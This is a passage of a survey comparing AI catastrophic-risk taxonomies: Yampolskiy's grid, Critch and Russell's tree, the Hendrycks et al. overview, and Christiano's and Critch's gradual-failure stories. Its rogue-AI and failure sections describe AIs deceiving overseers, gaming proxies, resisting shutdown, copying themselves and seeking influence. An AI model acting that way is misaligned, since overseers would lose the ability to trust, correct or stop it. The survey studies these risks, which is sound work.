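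The label "willful indifference" is unfair to some developers. A company might expect its system to pose a substantial risk, spend heavily to reduce that risk, release the system and cause a disaster anyway. Because the company did not intend to harm anyone, the taxonomy would classify the disaster as Type 4, the same as one caused by a company that didn't care. This is a realistic possibility, since AI executives were among those who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. A scheme for assigning responsibility should probably take into account whether a developer tried to prevent the harm.

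### Whose intent did Yampolskiy mean?

Critch and Russell thought Yampolskiy's grid was useful but not exhaustive, because it assumed that the creators of an AI system share a single intention. When different people build several systems for different purposes, there may be no single "creator's intent" to classify. In the flash crash, for example, each firm deliberately built an algorithm to make money, and none of them wanted to crash the market. It would be odd to say that the crash happened on purpose, but it isn't obvious whose mistake it was.

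In summarizing Yampolskiy's grid, Critch and Russell mention dangers that arise intentionally, by mistake or from the environment, but omit the column for systems that become dangerous independently. Yampolskiy put groups of individually safe AIs in that column, so he had noticed the kind of case they accuse him of missing. Their criticism still holds, however, because the column is for systems that modify themselves, and trading algorithms can cause a crash without modifying themselves.

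Critch and Russell remove such cases at the start. They call Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", a hedge in case the other five types don't cover everything. This works, but a drawback is that the tree reaches the question of intent only when one group is responsible. Suppose two hostile governments each build autonomous weapons, and the weapons interact in a way that starts a war neither side had planned. No unified group created the combination, so the case falls under Type 1, although both governments built their systems to kill people.

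Even a single group's intent can be hard to classify. Yampolskiy observed that an AI the Islamic State built to enforce its religious law might seem malevolent in the West, as an AI built to enforce liberal democracy might to the Islamic State. Both groups of builders would probably deny that they meant to harm anyone. Answering the fourth question therefore requires a standard of harm that doesn't come from the creators, which the tree doesn't provide.

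### Beside the 2020 tree

Critch and Russell's tree closely resembles the one in the 2020 report that Critch wrote with Krueger, though they don't cite that report or present their tree as a revision of the earlier one. Both trees start by separating cases according to whether one group was responsible, then whether it foresaw the size of the impact, and then whether it foresaw the danger. The 2023 paper also discusses single/single, multi/single and multi/multi delegation in the same terms as the 2020 report.

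| Tier 1 type in 2020 | Nearest type in 2023 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Uncoordinated development | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Covers any societal-scale harm |
| 1b. Unrecognized prepotence | 2. Bigger than expected | The creators overlook a major impact, which need not be unstoppable |
| 1c. Unrecognized misalignment | 3. Worse than expected | The creators overlook a substantial risk to society, which need not be fatal |
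| 1d. Involuntary deployment | None | Cases scatter, mostly between Types 2 and 4 |
| 1e. Voluntary deployment | 4, 5 and 6 | Indifference gets its own type, and malice splits into criminals and states |

Voluntary deployment, which in 2020 covered indifference, malice and moral confusion, gained the most detail. Once the subject includes pollution, misinformation and mental illness, people knowingly deploy harmful systems much more often, and one category would hold too many different cases. A company that accepts harm for profit also calls for different remedies than an army or a terrorist group.

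Involuntary deployment is no longer a separate category because the 2023 tree doesn't include a question about whether deployment was authorized. Suppose thieves steal a dangerous system from researchers who were studying it to defend against it. The classification depends on what it means to ask whether the researchers expected the system to have a major impact. If the question is about what they thought would actually happen, the answer is no, since they meant to keep the system locked up, and the theft belongs under Type 2, where Critch and Russell mention lab leaks. If the question is about what the system would do outside the laboratory, the answer is yes, and the case falls under willful indifference because the researchers knew the system was dangerous but meant no harm. Neither category accurately describes researchers who were careful and had their system stolen.

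Cases of moral confusion also fall into different categories. If a bad argument convinced the developer that the system was safe for society, the case is "worse than expected". If the developer saw the danger but thought a higher purpose justified it, the nearest fit is "willful indifference", though such a developer is far from indifferent.

The four social conditions in Tier 2 have no counterpart in the new tree, because it has only one level. Some of them reappear in the stories. For example, machines displace human workers in the production web, and a system might debilitate its user to get more attention. Willful indifference partly fills the gap, since Critch and Russell say it makes the harms in the three earlier types more likely. It is then a cause of other risks, as a development race was in 2020. But the tree also lists it as an alternative to those types, so adding up the cases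 under each type would underestimate how much harm indifference causes.

### Creators and users

The questions in the tree are about who created a technology, but some of the paper's examples depend on who used it. An identifiable group of scientists made the algorithm that predicts arrests, so the literal answer to the first question is yes, which puts the story under Type 2 or Type 3. The story seems to illustrate diffusion of responsibility (Type 1) because the employers and the police spread the harm. Critch and Russell's description of Type 1 refers to "creation or use", but the question that leads to it mentions only creation.

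The mismatch is larger for criminals. By the tree's wording, "criminal weaponization" requires creators who intend harm and don't work for a state. Yet the discussion of this type is about criminals who repurpose other people's systems, such as by using delivery drone software to carry explosives or altering a therapy program to inflict trauma. The main remedy also depends on well-meaning developers, who would add a check that blocks unacceptable requests, then scramble the program's code so that a hacker can't remove the check. This wouldn't stop a criminal who wrote the program. Critch and Russell also admit that the rigorous methods for scrambling code in this way are still too inefficient to be practical.

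Treating whoever alters a system as its creator is a reasonable way to save the classification for the therapy program, where the altered version is arguably a new product. It is less reasonable for a terrorist who asks an unaltered chatbot how to make a pathogen. The creator is then the company that made the chatbot, so the type depends on what the company expected, not on what the terrorist intended. The 2020 report excluded this route. The 2023 tree includes it, but probably under "worse than expected" or "willful indifference", where few people would look for terrorism.

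"Criminal" is also a loose name for the fifth type, because the last question separates states from everyone else, regardless of legality. A private security firm that legally built a weapon would fall under the criminal branch.

### No category for a misaligned system

The 2023 tree has no separate type for the most familiar route, a single AI that pursues the wrong goal. Yampolskiy's grid included an AI that passes every test for years and then takes over. In the tree, such an AI is Type 2 if its makers thought it was a minor product, Type 3 if they expected it to transform society for the better, and Type 4 if they saw the danger and released it anyway.

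Critch and Russell did this deliberately, because most research papers on societal-scale risk had concentrated on the misalignment of one advanced system. They wanted to broaden that focus without denying that misalignment is a problem. Russell was partly correcting his own 2019 book, which had treated humanity as one person and its machines as one machine. He and Critch write in the 2023 paper that this picture is not enough.

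The discussion of misalignment falls mostly under "worse than expected". A system that learns from user feedback may deceive its users or engage in what Critch and Russell call *racketeering*, creating new problems so that people rely on it more. Their partial remedy is the *assistance game*, in which an AI tries to serve a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are and has to learn them from the person's behaviour. Deception is then a poor strategy, because it distorts the AI's own evidence about what the person wants. The method can still fail if the designers set up the game incorrectly, and its simplest form doesn't address an AI that changes the person's preferences.

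Leaving out misalignment may not matter much to a regulator, since the company is accountable whether its system had a bad goal or a bad sensor. It matters more to an engineer, because specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, the causes that DeepMind separated in 2022, can both fall under the same type here, and a single cause can fall under several. Critch and Russell's tree also differs from how most people describe AI risk, in that it attributes expectations and intentions only to humans. *The AI risk repository*, in its March 2026 edition, attributes 42% of the risks it collected to the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38% to those of humans.

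### Later use

Later researchers have cited the tree more than they have built on it. *The AI risk repository* gives it as an example of a causal framework, one that sorts risks by how they arise instead of by the harm they do. But its team based their own causal taxonomy on Yampolskiy's grid, which they called simple, highly cited and comprehensive. They evidently didn't think Critch and Russell's objection was decisive, though their experience partly supports it. Some risks did not fit the grid, and the team revised it three times. The final version records who or what caused a risk, whether it was intentional and when it happened, with an "other" option for each. About a fifth of the risks have "other" as their cause, because the source was unclear or people and AI systems produced the risk together.

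The repository's team also found the broad categories of causal frameworks too vague to be useful on their own, so they built a second taxonomy that sorts risks by the kind of harm. Critch and Russell's tree has the same limit, and does not help a government decide whether to worry more about pandemics or power grids.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the six types among earlier schemes, but it records the tree's main criteria separately: whether a risk is intentional, whether it comes from humans or AI, and whether it involves one agent or many. An analyst could then classify the two governments whose weapons start an unplanned war as a case with many agents, and still record that both had built their systems to do harm. The drawback is that a risk no longer has a single type.

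Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts also gives some support for asking about creators first. The experts assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought action by users, or by companies that deploy other people's models, would come too late or be too small to prevent the most severe harms. But responsibility for preventing a harm is different from responsibility for causing it. Critch and Russell's tree includes governments only when they create the technology, so it has no branch for a regulator that saw a disaster coming and did nothing.

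## The four sources of catastrophic risk in the 2023 overview

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of danger: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Critch and Russell's tree instead starts with the people who created a technology. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside worked at the Center for AI Safety, which also published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and they wrote for a wide audience, with pictures and short stories. They define a catastrophe as an event with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. They call it existential if humanity could never recover, which covers a permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

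### Eight speculative hazards

A year earlier, two of the three had published a longer list for AI researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed their vocabulary from the engineers who keep chemical plants and aircraft safe. A *hazard* is a source of danger. The risk it creates also depends on exposure (how far people or property come into contact with it) and on vulnerability (how badly it can hurt them):

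Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. A chemical company can make a leak less risky by using milder chemicals, building the plant far from any town, or giving its workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the product by people's ability to cope. If humanity lost control of a powerful AI, that ability might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This isn't much help for calculation, because it makes every existential risk equally infinite, but it does explain why Hendrycks and Mazeika want to keep reducing such risks past the point where an ordinary industry would stop.

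They go on to list eight "speculative hazards and failure modes". All eight reappear in the 2023 overview, two of them split between categories.

| Hazard in 2022 | What it meant | Where it went in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | People use AI for chemical weapons, air combat, cyberattacks or nuclear command | Malicious use (terrorists) and AI race (armed forces) |
| Enfeeblement | People hand so much to machines that they can no longer govern themselves | AI race |
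| Eroded epistemics | Misinformation and persuasive AI make people less rational | Malicious use |
| Proxy misspecification | An AI pursues a flawed but measurable objective to an extreme | Rogue AIs, as "proxy gaming" |
| Value lock-in | Technology makes one powerful group's values permanent | Malicious use, under concentration of power |
| Emergent functionality | Models develop abilities or goals that nobody expected | Organizational risks (abilities) and rogue AIs (goals) |
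| Deception | An AI misleads people because this helps it reach its goals | Rogue AIs |
| Power-seeking | An AI acquires power because power helps with most goals | Rogue AIs |

The 2022 list mixes things people do with AI, changes in society and properties of a model. Four of its eight entries fall wholly or partly under rogue AIs, and half of one entry falls under organizational risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika also covered organizations in a separate passage, which divided risks by scope: those of a single AI system, the organization that runs it, and society at large. The organization's risks, which they called operational, included stolen models, a poor safety culture and *alarm fatigue*, in which people see so many warnings that they stop reacting.

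### What became of Yampolskiy's columns

Hendrycks and colleagues classify malicious use as an intentional cause of risk, an AI race as an environmental or structural cause, organizational risks as accidental, and rogue AIs as internal. They cite Yampolskiy's taxonomy for this division, whose grid has a column for each kind of cause. They roughly keep the columns and drop the distinction between dangers that arise before and after deployment, but they move much of what the columns contained.

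The environment column changed most. Yampolskiy used it for "miscellaneous cases related to the surroundings of the system". Besides the alien signal and the cosmic ray, his cases include a random search through all possible minds, the uploaded mind of an animal, and a computer that runs "junk" DNA as if it were a program. None of these cases involves competition, which he mentions mainly between machines and human workers. In the overview, the environment consists of rival companies and armed forces, whose competition pushes each of them to take risks. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, whereas Yampolskiy called some of the events in his column statistically highly unlikely.

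The other columns changed too. Yampolskiy classified a system whose designers gave it the wrong goal as a mistake, and reserved the internal column for systems that modify themselves. The overview treats a wrong goal as internal whether or not the system has changed itself, which leaves the accidental category for organizational failures. He placed robot soldiers under "on purpose", but the overview places them mostly under the AI race. The four labels come from Yampolskiy's grid, as the citation indicates, but the same risk may have a different label in the overview.

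### Malicious use, with bioterrorism first

Bioterrorism is the first specific risk in the overview. Critch and Krueger had left it out of their 2020 report because their scheme required the AI itself to be unstoppable. The overview only requires that AI be a source of catastrophe, so it includes a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen. This change began with the 2022 list, which had already put weaponization first.

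The section opens with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people by releasing poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could make such groups more capable of carrying out their aims. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, so AI assistants that increased the number a hundredfold would also increase the risk a hundredfold. Pathogens also give attackers an advantage because they can spread around the world before anyone has a defence. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its discovery.

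The proportionality is a rough assumption that holds only if the newcomers are as likely to attack as the present experts and as able to carry the attack out. People who train as virologists spend years under supervision, which probably discourages some of the dangerous ones, so the newcomers could be more likely to attack on average, though they would also have less laboratory practice. The overview's best evidence that AI helps comes from chemistry. In 2022, researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, though somebody would still have had to make them.

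Malicious use also covers people who release dangerous AI agents on purpose. A month after GPT-4 came out, somebody built ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets. The section also discusses propaganda and governments that use AI to make their power permanent. An AI-run surveillance state wouldn't need millions of willing officials, and it might survive the death of its dictator, which is when many dictatorships have fallen.

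Hendrycks and colleagues point out that keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands makes terrorism harder but also increases the risk of tyranny. To balance these risks, they want access to the most dangerous models restricted under a body that answers to voters.

The malicious use category includes people who mean no harm, such as a research team that publishes a biological model in the hope of saving lives, or people who grow fond of chatbots and demand that they become autonomous. Value lock-in can also happen without bad intent, because a society could make its present values permanent without noticing what was wrong with them. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems trained in the 1960s, whose moral defects many people at the time would not have seen.

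### The AI race

In a race, each side does what seems sensible for itself, and everyone ends up in more danger. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a country whose leaders think that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, perhaps fatally for everyone, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If they think defeat would end their nation, they may accept the 10% risk. If their opponents make the same calculation and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%, and neither side has gained much of an advantage. The example depends on the extreme 99% figure, and leaders who thought they could hold back and still avoid defeat would be much less tempted to automate. But leaders tend to be pessimistic about what a rival will do, so the temptation could be strong even when the true danger of defeat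 is modest.

The overview's main military example is a *flash war*, named after the flash crash of 2010. In this scenario, several countries automate their defences because people react too slowly. One system detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began. A similar near miss occurred in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be false and did not pass it on. An automated system might have followed the protocol, which called for a nuclear counterstrike.

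Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. In the 1960s, Ford was losing customers to foreign manufacturers and planned to design and build a new car in only 25 months. The result was the Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. An AI company that tests carefully may lose its market to one that doesn't.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that failing to stop AI races "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". In Kauk's 2026 survey, language models choosing among the same four sources overwhelmingly picked rogue AI. This difference may be partly because a race rarely kills anyone by itself. Someone who thinks a race would lead a company to release a rogue AI could reasonably give either answer.

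### Natural selection among AIs

None of the eight hazards of 2022 was evolution, which has a long discussion of its own in the 2023 section on races. The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold:

1. Individuals differ.
2. They pass their characteristics on.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different models, base new ones on the most successful old ones, and copy their rivals. Models that do more work on their own or are harder to switch off spread more widely.

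Hendrycks and colleagues expect this process to favour *selfish* AIs, meaning those with traits that expand their influence at people's expense. An AI with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second may earn more money and be copied more often. This could happen even if no designer wanted it. Hendrycks and colleagues also ask readers to imagine a new human species that never dies of old age, produces adult offspring for a few thousand dollars, and gets 30% faster at thinking and acting each year. After ten years, its members would think about 14 times as fast as at the start.

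People choose which AIs to copy, but the overview argues that competition leaves them little room to choose the safe ones. Its example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, changed its structure in 2019 to raise money, and lost safety-minded employees who founded Anthropic. Anthropic then decided that it too had to sell products. This is decent evidence that competition changes companies, but weaker evidence about the character of the models they sell. Customers also avoid products that they discover are deceiving them, so selection should work against deception that is easy to detect.

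The definition of selfishness is a bigger weakness. In the overview, an AI counts as selfish if it puts people out of work, becomes hard to do without, or is too well liked to delete. Markets will almost certainly favour such systems because they are useful and pleasant, but that doesn't mean markets will favour systems that would harm people to protect themselves, which the catastrophe requires. Hendrycks and colleagues say the effect will be strong if AIs adapt rapidly or competition is intense. Regulation could weaken it by making unsafe systems unprofitable.

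### Organizational risks

The overview's main addition is a category for accidents that an organization causes without malice or pressure from an AI race. Critch and Krueger had included accidental release and theft, but only as ways for a misaligned prepotent AI to escape. They focused on what the developers knew and allowed, while Hendrycks and colleagues examine what kind of organization lets such failures happen.

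"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" begins its discussion of organizational risks with Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Critch and Krueger had also cited. According to the theory, some accidents are inevitable however careful the staff are, because no one can fully foresee how the parts of a complex system will interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed whether certain valves were open. The tag was harmless until something else went wrong, when it kept the operators from noticing that a critical valve was closed.

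Hendrycks and colleagues think accidents are harder to prevent in AI than in nuclear power. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor, but AI developers can't fully explain how their models work, and flaws may stay hidden for years. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, turned out to have a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. OpenAI researchers training a model to write uplifting text accidentally reversed the sign of its reward while tidying the code, and the model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. Yampolskiy had imagined a hacker making the same reversal deliberately.

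Leaks are more serious for AI than for most dangerous technologies because anyone who has a leaked model can copy it. When a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax in 1979, at least 66 people died, but people who heard about the leak could not make copies of the spores. Criminals, competitors and governments also have reasons to steal a model. Hendrycks and colleagues add that researchers may cause accidents by deliberately training a dangerous model in order to study it, much as virologists sometimes make viruses more dangerous, if the model turns out to be more dangerous than they expected.

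According to the overview, *safety culture* largely explains why some organizations have disasters and others don't. In a good safety culture, people treat safety as a goal of their work instead of a constraint on it, and they can report problems without fear of punishment. In the overview's story about a bad one, an AI company hires a chief risk officer only to satisfy regulators. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers, and the other executives reply that competitors do less about safety. After a hacker nearly breaks into a bank with the company's model, the executives fix that one weakness and treat the failed attack as proof that their safeguards work. The officer resigns but tells nobody because of a non-disparagement agreement. Terrorists later use a more powerful model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

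Another of the overview's examples is less reliable. It repeats a former launch officer's claim that the code for unlocking American nuclear missiles was eight zeros until 1977, but the headline of the article it cites reports the Air Force's denial.

Since some accidents will happen anyway, Hendrycks and colleagues want several layers of protection, following the Swiss cheese model from engineering. Each layer has holes, but a danger only gets through if the holes line up. The 2022 paper measures reliability in "nines". A safeguard that works with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. Three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would together provide three nines, letting through one attack in a thousand. But independence is a strong assumption. If the same complacent executives run all three safeguards, they are likely to fail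 together, and the company may have little more than one nine. This is a good reason to treat the organization itself as a source of risk, and not just as one more layer of protection.

A company can also increase risk while trying to reduce it. Training a model to please its users makes it less likely to produce abusive language, and so safer by a common measure. But users also prefer clever assistants, so the same training makes the model more capable and potentially more dangerous. This problem was a main theme of Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper, which asked researchers to show that a method improves safety more than it improves general ability. The 2023 overview treats it as an organizational problem, along with *safetywashing*, in which a company presents ordinary product improvements as safety work. The overview proposes that at least 30% of a laboratory's research scientists work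 on safety.

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan leaves mistakes out, which is nearly the opposite of the 2023 overview's view of accidents. Both positions could be right about different companies, since DeepMind assumes a developer that tests properly and deploys gradually, and the overview is mostly about developers that don't.

Organizational failures are harder to separate from competition. Hendrycks and colleagues use the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of a disaster without competitive pressure, since the space race had largely ended. Yet they also blame NASA's determination to keep up the pace of launches, which is pressure of another kind. They classify two similar failures differently according to why nobody had prevented them. The Bhopal disaster of 1984 falls under the AI race because a pesticide company had cut maintenance and training as its profits fell.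 Sverdlovsk, where poor maintenance also contributed, is an organizational accident because the state ran the laboratory.

### Rogue AIs

The first three sources apply to many dangerous technologies. Hendrycks and colleagues consider only the fourth, rogue AIs, unique to AI. These systems pursue goals against human interests. An oil spill is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup, whereas a rogue AI might hide copies of itself in case somebody switched it off.

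The section describes four mechanisms:

- *Proxy gaming*: the AI exploits a flaw in the measure it was meant to maximize. In a boat-racing game, an OpenAI system found a spot where it could hit the same three targets again and again. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored more points than it would have by racing.
- *Goal drift*: the AI's goals change after training. People often start to want money for its own sake because it so regularly comes before things they enjoy, and an AI could pick up a new goal in a similar way.
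- *Power-seeking*: the AI wants power as a means. Even a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee afterwards.
- *Deception*: the AI learns to look good to its overseers. A robot that researchers were training to grasp a ball put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

Proxy gaming is close to what DeepMind calls specification gaming. Goal drift, unlike goal misgeneralization, can happen only if AIs keep learning after training or developers keep updating them, which Hendrycks and colleagues think likely. They describe the section on goal drift as the most speculative in the overview. On power-seeking, they reduce Carlsmith's argument to three premises and leave out his probabilities: people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, partly controlled agents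 will be easier to build than fully controlled ones and still attractive to use, and some of these partly controlled agents will seek power over humans.

Hendrycks and Mazeika labelled all eight hazards speculative in 2022. The 2023 overview applies the word to the mechanisms behind rogue AIs, which it contrasts with persistent threats such as malicious actors. The evidence for the four mechanisms is uneven. The boat and the robot hand are real cases, but neither system tried to gain power or resist its makers, and the overview relies on argument to connect such behaviour to a loss of control.

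### Four places to intervene

Suppose two companies are racing to release a model. One of them cuts its security budget, and an employee accidentally puts the model online. The model, which had only pretended to share its makers' goals, begins to copy itself onto other computers. A criminal finds one of the copies and uses it to attack a hospital. All four sources are present, and the overview has no rule for choosing among them. Critch and Russell's ordered questions would assign the case to a single type, though a reader might disagree with the result.

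Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that the sources overlap. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on security, somebody leaks its model, and a malicious user gets hold of it. In another, a race and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake more capable models for safer ones, which speeds up development and leaves less time to learn how to control the result. They present the four as "risk sources that warrant intervention", not as exclusive categories, and overlap does little harm for that purpose. An agreement to slow down, a proper security team, better methods for detecting deception and checks on who uses powerful models could each have interrupted the hospital case at a different point.

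Some of the remedies address more than one source of risk. Information security appears under organizational risks, although much of its value lies in keeping models away from criminals. Legal liability for developers appears under malicious use, but it would also discourage companies in an AI race from neglecting safety.

The overview also calls the four sources "proximate causes", a term that suits a terrorist better than a race. Critch and Krueger had put development races on a second tier, but the overview puts a race on the same level as the accident it causes. This gives races more attention, but it obscures the order in which things happen. The classification also fits awkwardly with the 2022 paper, which warned against looking for the "root cause" of a failure because complex systems fail through feedback loops and many contributing factors. The four sources make more sense as contributing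 factors than as rival explanations.

The same reasoning led Hendrycks and colleagues to include harms that are already happening. Disinformation and inequality are not existential risks today, but AI could make them much worse, and a society that gets used to ignoring them may end up in greater danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want people who care about extinction to support broad measures as well as technical research on control. Critch and Russell had used a similar argument to widen their scope, but neither group estimates the size of the effect.

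Some later writers have regrouped these sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has three main categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It discusses race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability in a separate section. This looks rather like a return to two levels, with two of the overview's four sources on the second. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which cites the overview, finds only two main pathways in discussions of extinction, and neither is a race. One combines accidents with misuse, and the other consists of AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests.

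## How gradual and multi-system failures became main categories

An AI race, one of the four sources of risk in the 2023 overview, has no single culprit, unlike a terrorist attack or a rogue AI. The early catalogues already contained a few such routes. Bostrom gave a chapter to worlds in which several powers compete, Sotala listed a gradual takeover, and Turchin and Denkenberger briefly described an "ascended economy". The blogger Scott Alexander had used that name for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving them.

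The early lists of routes to AI catastrophe included gradual and multi-system failures only as side entries. Between 2019 and 2025, other writers turned them into categories, under three labels that are easy to confuse. *Structural* refers to the cause, which is people's incentives rather than one actor's intent or error. *Gradual* refers to the speed of the failure, and *multi-agent* or *multipolar* to the number of AI systems or institutions involved.

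### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that an AI catastrophe probably won't follow the usual picture, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. His alternative has two parts.

In the first, machine learning pushes institutions towards whatever they can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because that depends on what kind of society he wants and whether she would help create it. Machine learning widens the gap between the two tasks. Police forces that want fewer complaints end up hiding their failures and intimidating the people who complain, and companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. For a while, people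 notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, and they hand that job to machines that also pursue something measurable.

Christiano calls gradual failure "going out with a whimper". There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people get richer for a while. Any country that slows down falls behind the others.

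In the second part, the "bang", training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. Such a system does well in training because that gains it influence, and tests for good behaviour may only teach it to look good. These systems cooperate until society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many machines failed together. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes a few of them fail, and the failures spread. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and find that the machines ignore it.

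Christiano gave no data and noted that none of the concerns was new. He didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he thought it very plausible that it would happen by default. His contribution was mainly to join the concerns into one story, in which the second part grows out of the first. He saw no sharp distinction between a system whose measure has broken down and one that has stopped pursuing the measure. The 2021 survey and DeepMind's grid later separated the parts again, giving each its own scenario or row.

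The slow part might not last very long. One reader of *What failure looks like* complained that its wording had misled people, including a journalist at Vox, into thinking machines would never take power by force. Christiano agreed that a takeover by force would follow, perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last chance to change the outcome. On this reading, "gradual" describes the stage at which people lose control, and the end could still closely resemble Bostrom's.

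### What accident and misuse leave out

A month before Christiano's essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticized the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that malfunctioned or the person who misused it. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent interpretation helped turn a crisis into a very large war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates what the two categories miss, because the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

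They ask whether the risk would have been much lower if one person or organization had behaved differently. If not, it makes sense to look at the structure. Similarly, someone who wants to prevent avalanches should ask why the slope became so steep, not only what set off the last one.

AI can change the structure within which people make decisions. If it helps one country track another's missile submarines, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis it may feel forced to strike first. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons at all. Structure can also affect how people build AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make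 the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

The Uber example is a good argument for paying attention to incentives, but it also shows why structural risk is an awkward category, since the crash was an accident with structural causes. This overlap wasn't a problem for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who called structure a "perspective" that should complement those of accident and misuse. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper made structural risk one of four areas of risk and limited it to harm that fixing any single party would not have prevented. By that rule the Uber crash probably isn't structural, because one team of engineers could have left emergency braking on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could fairly reply that another team under the same pressure might have switched it off too.

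### The Production Web

The best-known story in this group comes from Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He wanted to show how humanity could die out without any one person or machine being the cause. The story goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and competing companies use it to build assistants for managers.
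2. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that automate become faster, and the others fall behind.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing trade mostly with one another, because they can close deals more quickly that way. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
4. People get cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments, so it's hard to show in court that anyone has suffered harm. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Even board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them.
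5. People finally agree that the web is working against their survival. By then it supplies their basic needs, and they can't stop it.
6. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and governments try harder to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones and then relax their own. In a much faster version, software-run organizations start covering the Earth with factories after about a year.

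He calls this kind of pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning it tends to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who leads. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Realigning or shutting down one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

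The same pattern can also unfold very quickly. Critch's example is a flash war, like the one in the 2023 overview, in which a false alarm triggers automatic retaliation. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they have public orders to retaliate whenever the detection system reports an attack.

In 2023, Critch and Russell retold the Production Web as an example of diffusion of responsibility. In their version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status instead of just maximizing production. The software learned these goals by imitating business leaders. The ending is also less certain, since people might manage to shut the web down, though doing so would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine.

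Critch and Russell support the story with analogies. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. People built the oil industry but find it very hard to regulate. Both cases make it believable that humanity could come to depend on something harmful, but neither shows that a group of companies could supply all its own needs without people, which no group of companies has come close to doing.

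The variations are also weaker evidence than they look, because in all of them people fail to agree to slow down. They show that the ending doesn't depend on whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, but a critic who thinks governments would agree to slow down can reject every version.

### A slow build-up and a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh classified AI catastrophes by how quickly they unfold. Her *decisive* hypothesis is the traditional one, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe. In her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The philosopher Toby Ord had described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excluded the accumulative kind.

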